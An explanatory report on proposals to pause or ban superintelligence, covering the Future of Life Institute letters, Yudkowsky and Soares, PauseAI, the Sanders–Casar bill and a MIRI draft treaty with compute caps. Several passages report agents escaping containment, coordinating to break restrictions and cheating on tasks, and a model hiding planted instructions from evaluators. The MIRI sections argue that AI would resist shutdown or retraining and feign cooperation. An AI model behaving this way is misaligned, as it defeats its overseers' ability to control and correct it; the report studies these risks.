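# Calls to ban superintelligence or shut down frontier AI development, and whether they allow compromise

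## What the campaigns want stopped, and how a pause differs from a ban

Since 2023 some researchers, campaigners and politicians have argued that nobody should build artificial intelligence more capable than humans, and that governments should use the law to stop the work leading to it. Their greatest fear is that people would lose control of such a system and that everyone could die as a result. Many also object to mass unemployment and to the power a few companies would gain.

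The campaigns ask for different things. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked AI companies to stop one kind of work for at least six months. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky responded the same month in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which called for an indefinite worldwide halt. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently in the United States. Sanders will try again in January 2027 with a Democratic majority in the Senate, according to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). Several other demands fall between a six-month pause and a permanent ban. They specify what would end the restrictions, and much of the dispute over compromise is about what that should be.

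### The terms

Most of the argument concerns the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the network's outputs. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so they find out what a model can do largely by testing it after it has been trained. This helps to explain why campaigners target training as well as the sale of finished products. Yudkowsky thinks a laboratory could cross a critical line without noticing.

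Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a training run. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The figure 10²⁵ FLOP recurs in the proposals. Stop AI, a civil-resistance group, gives this as roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Compute is a convenient target because large runs need many specialised chips (GPUs), which very few firms can make. *Theory of Change*, by the protest and lobbying group PauseAI, traces virtually all training chips to one designer (Nvidia), one manufacturer (TSMC) and one supplier of the machines that print them (ASML).

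Compute is less convenient as a measure of what a model can do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute would not freeze progress, because better data and algorithms keep letting developers get more from the same amount of compute. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem and wants the cap lowered over the years.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change. In March 2023, a limit set at GPT-4's level would have affected only future systems, but every leading model is now well past it.

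Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can do. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Campaigners also worry that AGI could lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Nobody has shown how to do this reliably for a system that is smarter than the people checking it.

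These definitions vary, which matters a good deal for a law. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, sets a lower bar. It includes systems that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to what others call AGI. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model named Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman is right, the bill's definition, read literally, might already cover a product on the market, though that product could fall well short of the Statement's bar.

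### AI in December 2026

Frontier systems now write software, carry out research and work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps with little supervision, sometimes in large groups. Some of the evidence of their ability comes from accidents. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists several from the summer of 2026, chosen to support a ban. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged cases in which their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI also took nearly two weeks to notice that more than 1,000 of its agents had found their own way on to the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions.

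Many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's introduction to its Statement. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported new demands for a halt alongside a Meta chief's warning in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving". Governments have also taken up this goal. Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and the same week he told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

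### The six-month letter

The campaign for a halt first reached a wide public through a letter in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the key actors. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they did not want to pause AI development in general, and they cited human cloning as a technology that society had already held back from pursuing.

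Business Insider reported an early count of 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A Future of Life Institute newsletter also listed the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The total later reached 31,810.

No pause followed, and companies went on training larger models. PauseAI's website still explains the lack of a pause, which its organisers blame on the race to lead in AI rather than on a shortage of worried experts or public support. They say that the best model commands a far higher price, that countries expect strategic power from leading, and that politicians who understood the danger might still refuse to slow their own industry. This is a campaign's explanation of its own lack of success, and it leaves out people who heard the case for a pause and found it weak. But a weak case would not explain why people inside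 the laboratories who accept the risk have carried on, and the race does.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the letter also hurt the people it was meant to help. He declined to sign it in 2023 but was glad it existed, a reaction he has since called a mistake. He argues that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as though they had all wanted that particular pause.

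Yudkowsky did not sign either, for the opposite reason. He thought a six-month pause was better than nothing but far too short, since he estimated that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. The letter also set only a time limit for ending the pause. It described the protocols its drafters hoped for, but named nobody to judge whether those protocols were good enough and did not say what should happen if the six months passed without any.

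### Four questions that separate the demands

A pause is a temporary halt with an end date or a condition for resuming. A conditional prohibition stays in force until its stated conditions are met. A permanent ban has no stated condition for ending it, although "permanent" describes only the wording of the demand, since Congress can repeal any law it passes.

The labels "pause" and "ban" are a weak guide to what a campaign wants. PauseAI calls its demand a temporary pause, but it could become permanent. PauseAI (2025) concedes that the alignment problem may have no solution, and says that in that case nobody should ever train the systems in question. It is more useful to compare demands by what they would forbid, how long they would last, what would end them, and how anyone would enforce them.

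The campaigns' demands differ in how much of today's industry they would affect. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, and Mowshowitz argues that the Statement would barely affect AI development for some years if its critics are right that superintelligence is a long way off. A compute threshold would take effect much sooner. PauseAI (2024) set its threshold at models more powerful than GPT-4. Four months later, its organisers replaced that comparison with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and kept their compute limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Stop AI goes further than either and wants governments to destroy existing models.

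The length of a halt is easily confused with the conditions for ending it. The 2023 letter set only a length, while the Statement instead sets two conditions. Yudkowsky calls for an "indefinite" halt, which rules out a set date for resuming but leaves open whether anything else could justify resuming.

The proposed enforcement ranges from a voluntary agreement among companies to prison sentences and military force. PauseAI's organisers want individual countries to act immediately, but do not expect any of them to hold back for long unless the others do the same. Sanders and Casar would start with American law and have American diplomats seek a worldwide ban.

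Their bill has two rows in the table because it combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI.

| Demand | What it would forbid | How long | What would end it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passing of the date | Public, verifiable agreement among companies; failing that, a government moratorium |
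| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Large training runs and the large chip clusters behind them | Indefinitely | No stated test | Multinational agreements, tracking of all GPUs sold, a falling compute ceiling, airstrikes on rogue data centres |
| PauseAI, 2025 version | Training general systems above 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters or 86% on MMLU, without a guarantee of safety | Until the conditions hold | Knowledge of how to build such systems safely; democratic control over them | Treaty, international agency, chip tracking, inspections, incentives for whistleblowers |
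| Future of Life Institute, Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until the conditions hold | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control; strong public buy-in | None specified |
| Stop AI | General-purpose models at GPT-4's level or above, existing ones included | Permanently | Nothing | Federal agency, hardware tracking, destruction of models, break-up of developers |
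| Sanders and Casar, 2026: the ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Permanently | Nothing stated | New federal department, up to 20 years in prison, a "corporate death penalty" |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026: the pause | Advanced AI development | Temporarily | A working regulator with rules and a review process | The same department and penalties |

The table leaves out measures short of a halt, such as licences or speed limits. Campaigners disagree sharply about them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law to slow the development of advanced AI, safety experts objected that it would still allow dangerous progress.

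### Whether "absolutist" is the right word

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that is not absolute, because it includes two conditions for lifting it. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", in a press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, as Mowshowitz records, and took its signatories for absolutists who would refuse whatever the evidence showed.

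Yudkowsky is the more obvious candidate for the label, but even he writes that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, given enough preparation and new science. Researchers at his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have since drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt development until it could go ahead without the risks they fear.

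According to Finke, most proposals to limit AI treat the limits as temporary. He calls a condition that loosens them a relaxation condition, and one that ends the agreement a termination condition. Some authors want neither. Finke cites a 2023 work in which Anthony Aguirre argued that certain levels of capability should stay off limits permanently. Aguirre is also the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which launched the Statement with its two conditions, so he is linked to both permanent and conditional limits.

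Even a prohibition with a published condition for lifting it may amount to a ban, because the condition may be impossible to meet. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever satisfied both of the Statement's tests. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the condition itself. He said he would have kept quiet about a plain declaration that "we shouldn't do this ever", but the "until proven safe" part worried him because he could not see how existing research could go on under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, had thought the clause was there to win over people like Ball.

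Some supporters of the permanent ban defend it in provisional terms. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, called a ban on superintelligence "a positive change for the foreseeable future" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Sanders said in a Senate speech that the experts' fears might turn out to be misplaced, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). This is a reason for caution while the danger is uncertain, but it does not explain why the ban should continue after the uncertainty is resolved.

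## Yudkowsky and Soares: stop now, because the first failure would be final

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim than Sanders, who asks for caution because the experts might be right. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the death of everyone on Earth is "the obvious thing that would happen". He and Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who is now president of MIRI, defended the same forecast at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their demand for a worldwide halt rests on this forecast, which depends heavily on the premise that humanity will get only one attempt at making such a system safe. Many informed critics doubt that premise.

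### The 2023 essay, step by step

Yudkowsky argues that the makers of a modern AI system can't check what it is aiming at, because the system is an enormous array of numbers that nobody can read. He accepts that engineers could in principle build a machine that cares about people, but says nobody knows how. He expects a system without that care to neither love nor hate people, and to have other uses for the atoms in their bodies. In his view, the danger comes from the system's skill at finding actions that bring about the outcome it is pursuing, whether or not it is conscious.

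Yudkowsky expects humanity to lose to a hostile superintelligence, as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He thinks confining the system to a computer would not help for long. Some laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email, which would give the system a way to start building things in the physical world.

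Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that engineers can learn from most failures, such as a bridge collapse, but that nobody will be left to investigate if the first superintelligence kills everyone. The first attempt that matters therefore has to succeed, which Yudkowsky calls an extraordinary thing to ask of any science. He thinks AI is nowhere near ready for it, and says the whole field would have to close tomorrow if it were held to the safety standards for an ordinary road bridge.

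Yudkowsky based his estimate of thirty years or more on the history of the field, which took over sixty years to reach the systems of 2023. He used "safe" to mean only that a superintelligence does not kill everyone. He saw no adequate plan for achieving this. OpenAI intended to have future AI systems do the alignment research, which he thought should make any sensible person panic, and he said that DeepMind had no plan at all.

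Yudkowsky wants governments to intervene because he doesn't think the laboratories can stop themselves. He says many of their researchers expect a catastrophe but carry on because others would continue if they resigned. He therefore wants a halt that binds everyone, including militaries, and that governments would enforce with airstrikes if necessary.

These steps are separate claims, so a reader could agree that nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals and still doubt that a system with slightly wrong goals would kill everyone, or that it would win if it tried. Yudkowsky mostly asserts those two points in the essay, which he wrote for a general magazine. MIRI's researchers have argued for them more fully elsewhere.

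### Why he would not sign the six-month letter

Yudkowsky refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter, but he did not reject every partial measure. He thought the six-month pause it proposed was better than nothing, and he said he respected everyone who had signed. He objected that six months was too short and that the letter dealt with AI able to compete with humans, while he thinks the danger lies in what happens after AI becomes smarter than humans.

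He also objected to putting his name to a description of the problem that he thought was false. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing that AI might cause extinction, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it. He thought this was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. He wrote that such people deserved to know how bad things were, and he did not want anyone to tell them that six months would fix it. He was still willing to see small steps taken, and would have supported a six-month pause if it had been part of a plan that would save the world.

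He had not always wanted a political solution either. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard (recounted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In the discussion of that post, he told people who hoped for a ban on AGI to try first for a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought this would be far easier than banning AGI and would teach them how hard such bans are to win. MIRI had long favoured technical work over policy, but by January 2024 its new chief executive was describing policy as "a glimmer of hope". When a reader later traced this change, Yudkowsky replied that he was still no great optimist about policy, but that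 there was "just nothing else left".

### Why training might produce the wrong goals

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which the institute keeps on its website as the fuller account of its position, gives much of the reasoning that the essay leaves out. It first claims that AI will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to surpassing every human player in three days, without training on any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

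According to the argument about goals, an AI that is useful for long projects must be able to change its plans when it meets unexpected obstacles, while still pursuing the same aim. Stockfish does this in chess, dropping tactics that stop working while still playing to win. MIRI expects a superintelligence to be just as persistent in the wider world, where people can be obstacles. If they switched the system off or gave it a different goal, it could no longer reach its original one. A capable system would therefore have a reason to prevent both, even with no instinct for survival. It would also have a reason to gather money, computers and influence, because these help with almost any goal.

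This would matter much less if developers could choose the goal reliably. MIRI's researchers see two difficulties. Outer alignment is the problem of picking a goal that stays safe when a very capable system pursues it to the limit. Inner alignment is the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system, which they consider more fundamental. Training adjusts a network according to what it does, and developers have no dependable way to check what produces that behaviour. MIRI compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, yet it gave people a taste for sugar and fat rather than a desire to pass on as many genes as possible. That taste was once a fair guide to good food, but it now draws people to junk food.

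The comparison with evolution is good evidence that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another. It is much weaker evidence of how far an AI's goals would stray from what its developers intended, because developers can choose the training data, test the result and train again, and evolution did none of this. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but its researchers think the two are still alike in the way that matters, because both settle on simple solutions that work and then build on them.

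### The book, and the conditions its title leaves out

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared on 16 September 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the first part explains why AI is dangerous, the second tells a fictional story of how a disaster might happen, and the third discusses what to do. The reviewer says the title is blunt because MIRI's leaders believe that the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might turn against AI if somebody put the case plainly.

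The book's claim is more conditional than its title. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and an understanding of AI like today's. Yudkowsky's TIME essay has a similar condition, "anything remotely like the current circumstances", and *The Problem*, by MIRI's researchers, refers to the field's current technical understanding and methods. In their most quoted estimate, MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term.

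These qualifiers make the conclusion depend on what researchers know. If someone found a very different way to build AI that let its makers choose and check its goals, the prediction would not cover the result, and Yudkowsky and Soares could support building it without giving up any principle. But "remotely like" is vague enough that it could still apply after a great deal of progress, and the wording includes no test that a laboratory could pass to show it had solved the problem.

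Some reviewers thought the book's argument was weak. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing but significantly less coherent, with premises they never fully explain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treated the book as the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom. They say critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. They wrote that a reader would expect a book with such a title to be full of evidence, and questioned what it offered.

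### What a halt would be for

Yudkowsky wants the halt to give researchers time to develop science that does not exist yet. In TIME he wrote that surviving a superintelligence would probably also require a kind of AI that is not a giant array of unreadable numbers. MIRI likewise expects that AI can be built without the present defects, but calls this a long-term hope, unrealistic for systems built soon.

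One compromise would be to let one careful group continue while everyone else stops. MIRI (2025) considered a version in which a single project, under tight international control, does all the frontier work and every other project is illegal. It concluded that by far the most likely outcome is still that everyone dies, because the project's scientists would know no more than anyone else about how to control what they were building. A single project would end the race between companies and countries, which many people who worry about AI blame, but it would not solve this problem.

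If Yudkowsky could write the laws himself, he might exempt AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, provided that developers used no text from the internet and stopped training before the systems began to talk or plan. He would give up even this exemption if it complicated the halt at all. In the book, he and Soares also suggest enhancing human intelligence, in the hope that more capable people could solve a problem that today's researchers have failed to solve. Humanity might then eventually resume development, although the essay names nobody to decide when that would be safe. Researchers at MIRI later worked out the practical arrangements for a halt in their draft international agreement.

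In a note he added two days after the essay appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the policy and that he expected everyone to die. He had called for it anyway because a coalition of nuclear powers could still choose it if enough people "decided that they didn't want to die".

### The authors' view a year later

On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and Soares gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". According to their anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), the book became an instant bestseller and won praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress.

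Most of their review of the year is about what AI systems did. By March, Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack at the level of a nation state, and in April the company announced a project to prevent the security crisis this threatened. Yudkowsky and colleagues also describe the summer's escapes, in which AI agents cooperated to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. They complain that OpenAI was slow to admit what had happened and that its first announcements made the events sound much less serious than they were.

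The incidents fit well with Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks would also make it push past obstacles, including ones its developers had put there on purpose. The summer's events are weaker evidence for the rest of the book's argument, because the agents were not superintelligent and people regained control of them.

Neither author has softened his demand. MIRI holds that extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development, and that a sufficiently aggressive response could still prevent it. In September 2026, Soares urged people to act on the warning signs immediately (*How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares 2026). The following month he said that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left (*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino 2026). This estimate does not necessarily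 make him more hopeful than MIRI, whose figure of 90% assumes that governments do nothing drastic and sets no date. Soares's estimate covers only the next ten years and allows for both a halt and slower progress.

### Is there really only one attempt?

Both sides agree that researchers can experiment on AI today and survive their mistakes. They disagree about how much this practice will help with what MIRI calls the "first critical try", the first time that people run a system capable of defeating them. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't bring back for repairs after launch.

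MIRI thinks testing weaker systems is worth little, because many of the problems that matter appear only once a system is strong enough to be dangerous. Developers who reject every version of a system that shows a worrying pattern of thought may also spoil their own evidence, because they may end up with one whose worrying thoughts are harder to see. As an example of what testing can miss, MIRI cites a January 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave an AI secret instructions during training. The AI kept them secret under evaluation and reasoned, though poorly, about when to lie so that its evaluators would release it. Because the researchers planted the instructions deliberately, the experiment shows that tests can miss a hidden aim, but not how often ordinary training would create one.

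Critics reply that practice under one set of conditions usually carries over to another. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant agrees that conditions in which mistakes kill everyone differ from conditions in which they don't, but says the two may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The participant complains that Yudkowsky and Soares argue too abstractly to show that this particular change of conditions is one of the risky ones.

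Gradual progress makes the reply stronger. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, the first one that could defeat humanity would closely resemble a predecessor that could not, and developers would already have studied that predecessor and corrected its faults. They would also have had years to improve their methods. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if alignment were falling further and further behind, GPT-4 should have behaved worse than GPT-3, but OpenAI reported that it behaved better.

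MIRI answers that a small increase in ability can still cause a large change in behaviour. If a system wanted something its makers would forbid but was too weak to get it, resistance would only lead them to retrain it, so its best course would be to cooperate. Once it was strong enough to win, it would no longer have that reason to cooperate. Until then it would pass the same tests as a system that was truly on its makers' side, and even a long record of good behaviour would not help them tell the two apart.

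This answer makes MIRI's position harder to defend, because it requires the weaker system to already have a hidden long-term aim and enough self-control never to reveal it, through a long series of models that developers are watching closely. Critics can reasonably expect some of those models to reveal such an aim. MIRI expects this too, and says that the first systems to attempt deception will be bad at it. It fears that people will wrongly conclude from these clumsy attempts that the behaviour is harmless.

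This got something like a test in summer 2026, when agents escaped from supposedly secure environments, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79*. On this evidence the critics were right that serious failures would show up early, in systems weak enough for people to survive them. Members of Congress demanded action, and investigators learned a good deal about what the agents had done. The two sides disagree about whether developers can turn those lessons into fixes that also hold for much stronger systems, and the incidents don't settle that. Kraus, who reviewed the book before the escapes, had concluded that the case for doom rests on unsettled questions.

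The reply that progress will be gradual also depends on people having time to study each system before the next one arrives, and they may not have much. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that without a slowdown superintelligence could well come by early 2028, and that AI will greatly speed up AI research during 2027. He relies on a November 2026 assessment by the evaluation group METR of how far Anthropic has automated its own research. His forecast is one researcher's reading of recent evidence, but if it is even roughly right, developers might pass through many small steps in a few months, with AI systems doing most of the work and few people able to follow it. That would considerably weaken the critics' case.

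Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wants a pause now because he expects many basic disputes about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He does not claim that this figure is precise, and chose it to reflect how many of those disputes remain open.

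A halt can therefore appeal to people who are much less certain than Yudkowsky. A reader of the TIME essay illustrated this with a calculation about flying. If a safe flight is worth +10 to the passenger, a fatal one is worth −1,000, and the chance of surviving is *x*, then the expected value of flying is 10*x* − 1,000(1 − *x*), which is above zero only if *x* is greater than about 0.99. On those numbers, a 1% risk of extinction would be enough to make building AGI a bad bet. The reader made the values up, and the calculation leaves out any drawbacks or risks of staying at home, while a halt might have some.

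The premise that we get only one attempt affects the terms of the halt more than the choice of whether to halt. Someone who shares Irving's doubts but thinks weaker systems can teach us most of what we need to know could accept a pause of a few years and let experiments continue under supervision. Yudkowsky can't accept those terms because he thinks the experiments would leave the most dangerous problems undiscovered.

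## How a worldwide halt would work: the draft agreement from MIRI researchers

Yudkowsky's TIME essay described a worldwide halt only in outline. In November 2025 four MIRI researchers, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, turned the idea into a draft treaty in their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft has fifteen articles, with notes on the researchers' reasoning and on precedents from arms control. In July 2026 the paper was published in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference.

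The draft agreement is meant to stop developers both from using more compute and from finding better methods. It would cap the compute in a training run, require the chips that supply it to be registered and monitored, and ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable. Much of the plan's difficulty comes from the research ban, because research needs little equipment and is therefore harder to control than chips.

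The drafters define superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for this, so the agreement presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the numerical limits would matter far more than the definition.

### Who would run it

The United States and China would lead the coalition. The drafters estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join, but would leave control with an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency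 beneath it.

This agency would approve training runs, keep the register of chips, and decide which research is too dangerous. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately change the compute limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

An earlier version shared power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a conference of all member states and a fifteen-seat council that would decide most questions by majority. Under Article IV, a developer who asked to train a medium-sized model and heard nothing for thirty days could go ahead. In the later draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Under those rules, a Brazilian university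 would need permission from two foreign governments to train a model well below today's frontier. The drafters expect the United States and China each to insist on checking compliance for themselves. That is plausible, but other countries would have to accept rules they could not change.

### The thresholds, with a worked example

The agreement sets three limits on training compute and one on chips. It measures chips against Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

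| Limit | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Larger training runs need advance approval and monitoring; smaller ones need neither |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may exceed this when training an existing model further |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may exceed this in a training run |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or more memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 GB) | The chips must be in a declared facility, under monitoring |

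To see how a developer would fare, take the usual estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words a model reads. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token. Roughly two are used to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the network during training.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would forbid this because it is more than six times the Strict Threshold. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the same data takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the Strict Threshold but 72 times the Monitored Threshold. Its developer would have to submit the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and use only methods on an approved list. The agency could ask for copies of the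 model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

Because the cap applies to total compute, the first developer could keep all 70 billion parameters and cut the training data to about 2.4 trillion tokens, though the model would probably be weaker. The second could avoid the approval process by training on no more than about 200 billion tokens.

If the 70-billion-parameter model already existed when the agreement took effect, people could keep using it. They could also train it on about 240 billion more tokens, less than 2% of the original run, before reaching the post-training limit, though they would need approval after the first 24 billion.

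These limits are low. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), exceed the cap, and a training run that just reaches it costs about a million dollars. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the caps in four proposals, and MIRI's is the lowest. Aguirre's is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher, and he would not require a licence or monitoring for runs below 10²⁵, some of which MIRI's researchers would ban.

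In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the researchers say they would rather limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit compute because a developer can calculate it before training. They admit that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and call their cap a "gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build it with the methods available when the agreement begins. They compare this uncertainty to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. The comparison supports a low cap but gives little support to any particular number, and the researchers describe their thresholds as guesses that negotiators should revise.

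### What would stay legal

The agreement is meant to leave today's AI in use. People could still run services such as ChatGPT on existing models, including those that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Companies would still own their chips, but some would have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely. Anyone could own up to sixteen H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, without declaring them.

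Researchers could still develop AI for specific jobs such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics. The agency could also grant exemptions that allow training runs above the cap for safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The drafters still expect substantial drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI systems that companies would otherwise have built, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Even existing models could stay in use only if inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Otherwise, operators would have to switch the chips off.

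### Finding the chips and checking their use

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, move it to a declared facility if necessary, and give the agency a register of its chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Machines with connections faster than 25 gigabits a second would count as one cluster, so developers could not avoid the limit by spreading a cluster across several buildings.

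The search would begin with the biggest sites. The drafters expect authorities to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years to find the rest, though the treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for all of them. Small clusters are hard to find but slow. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They would take about seventeen months to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the example.

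New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to its data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Access to chips would be one of the rewards for joining, since members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips (those made with 28-nanometre technology or better).

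Once the chips are in a declared facility, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so connecting the chips with slow cables would allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and heat, and rerun some of the operator's declared computations to check whether the results match.

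Monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace much of this work, but the researchers think secure ones are two to five years away. Until then, foreign inspectors would need regular access to data centres. Countries could negotiate less intrusive checks for military sites, but other members might see this as unfair.

### Secret facilities

A common objection is that countries would cheat, and MIRI published a reply the day after the report came out. Very large sites are difficult to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can see the transmission lines. The drafters think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

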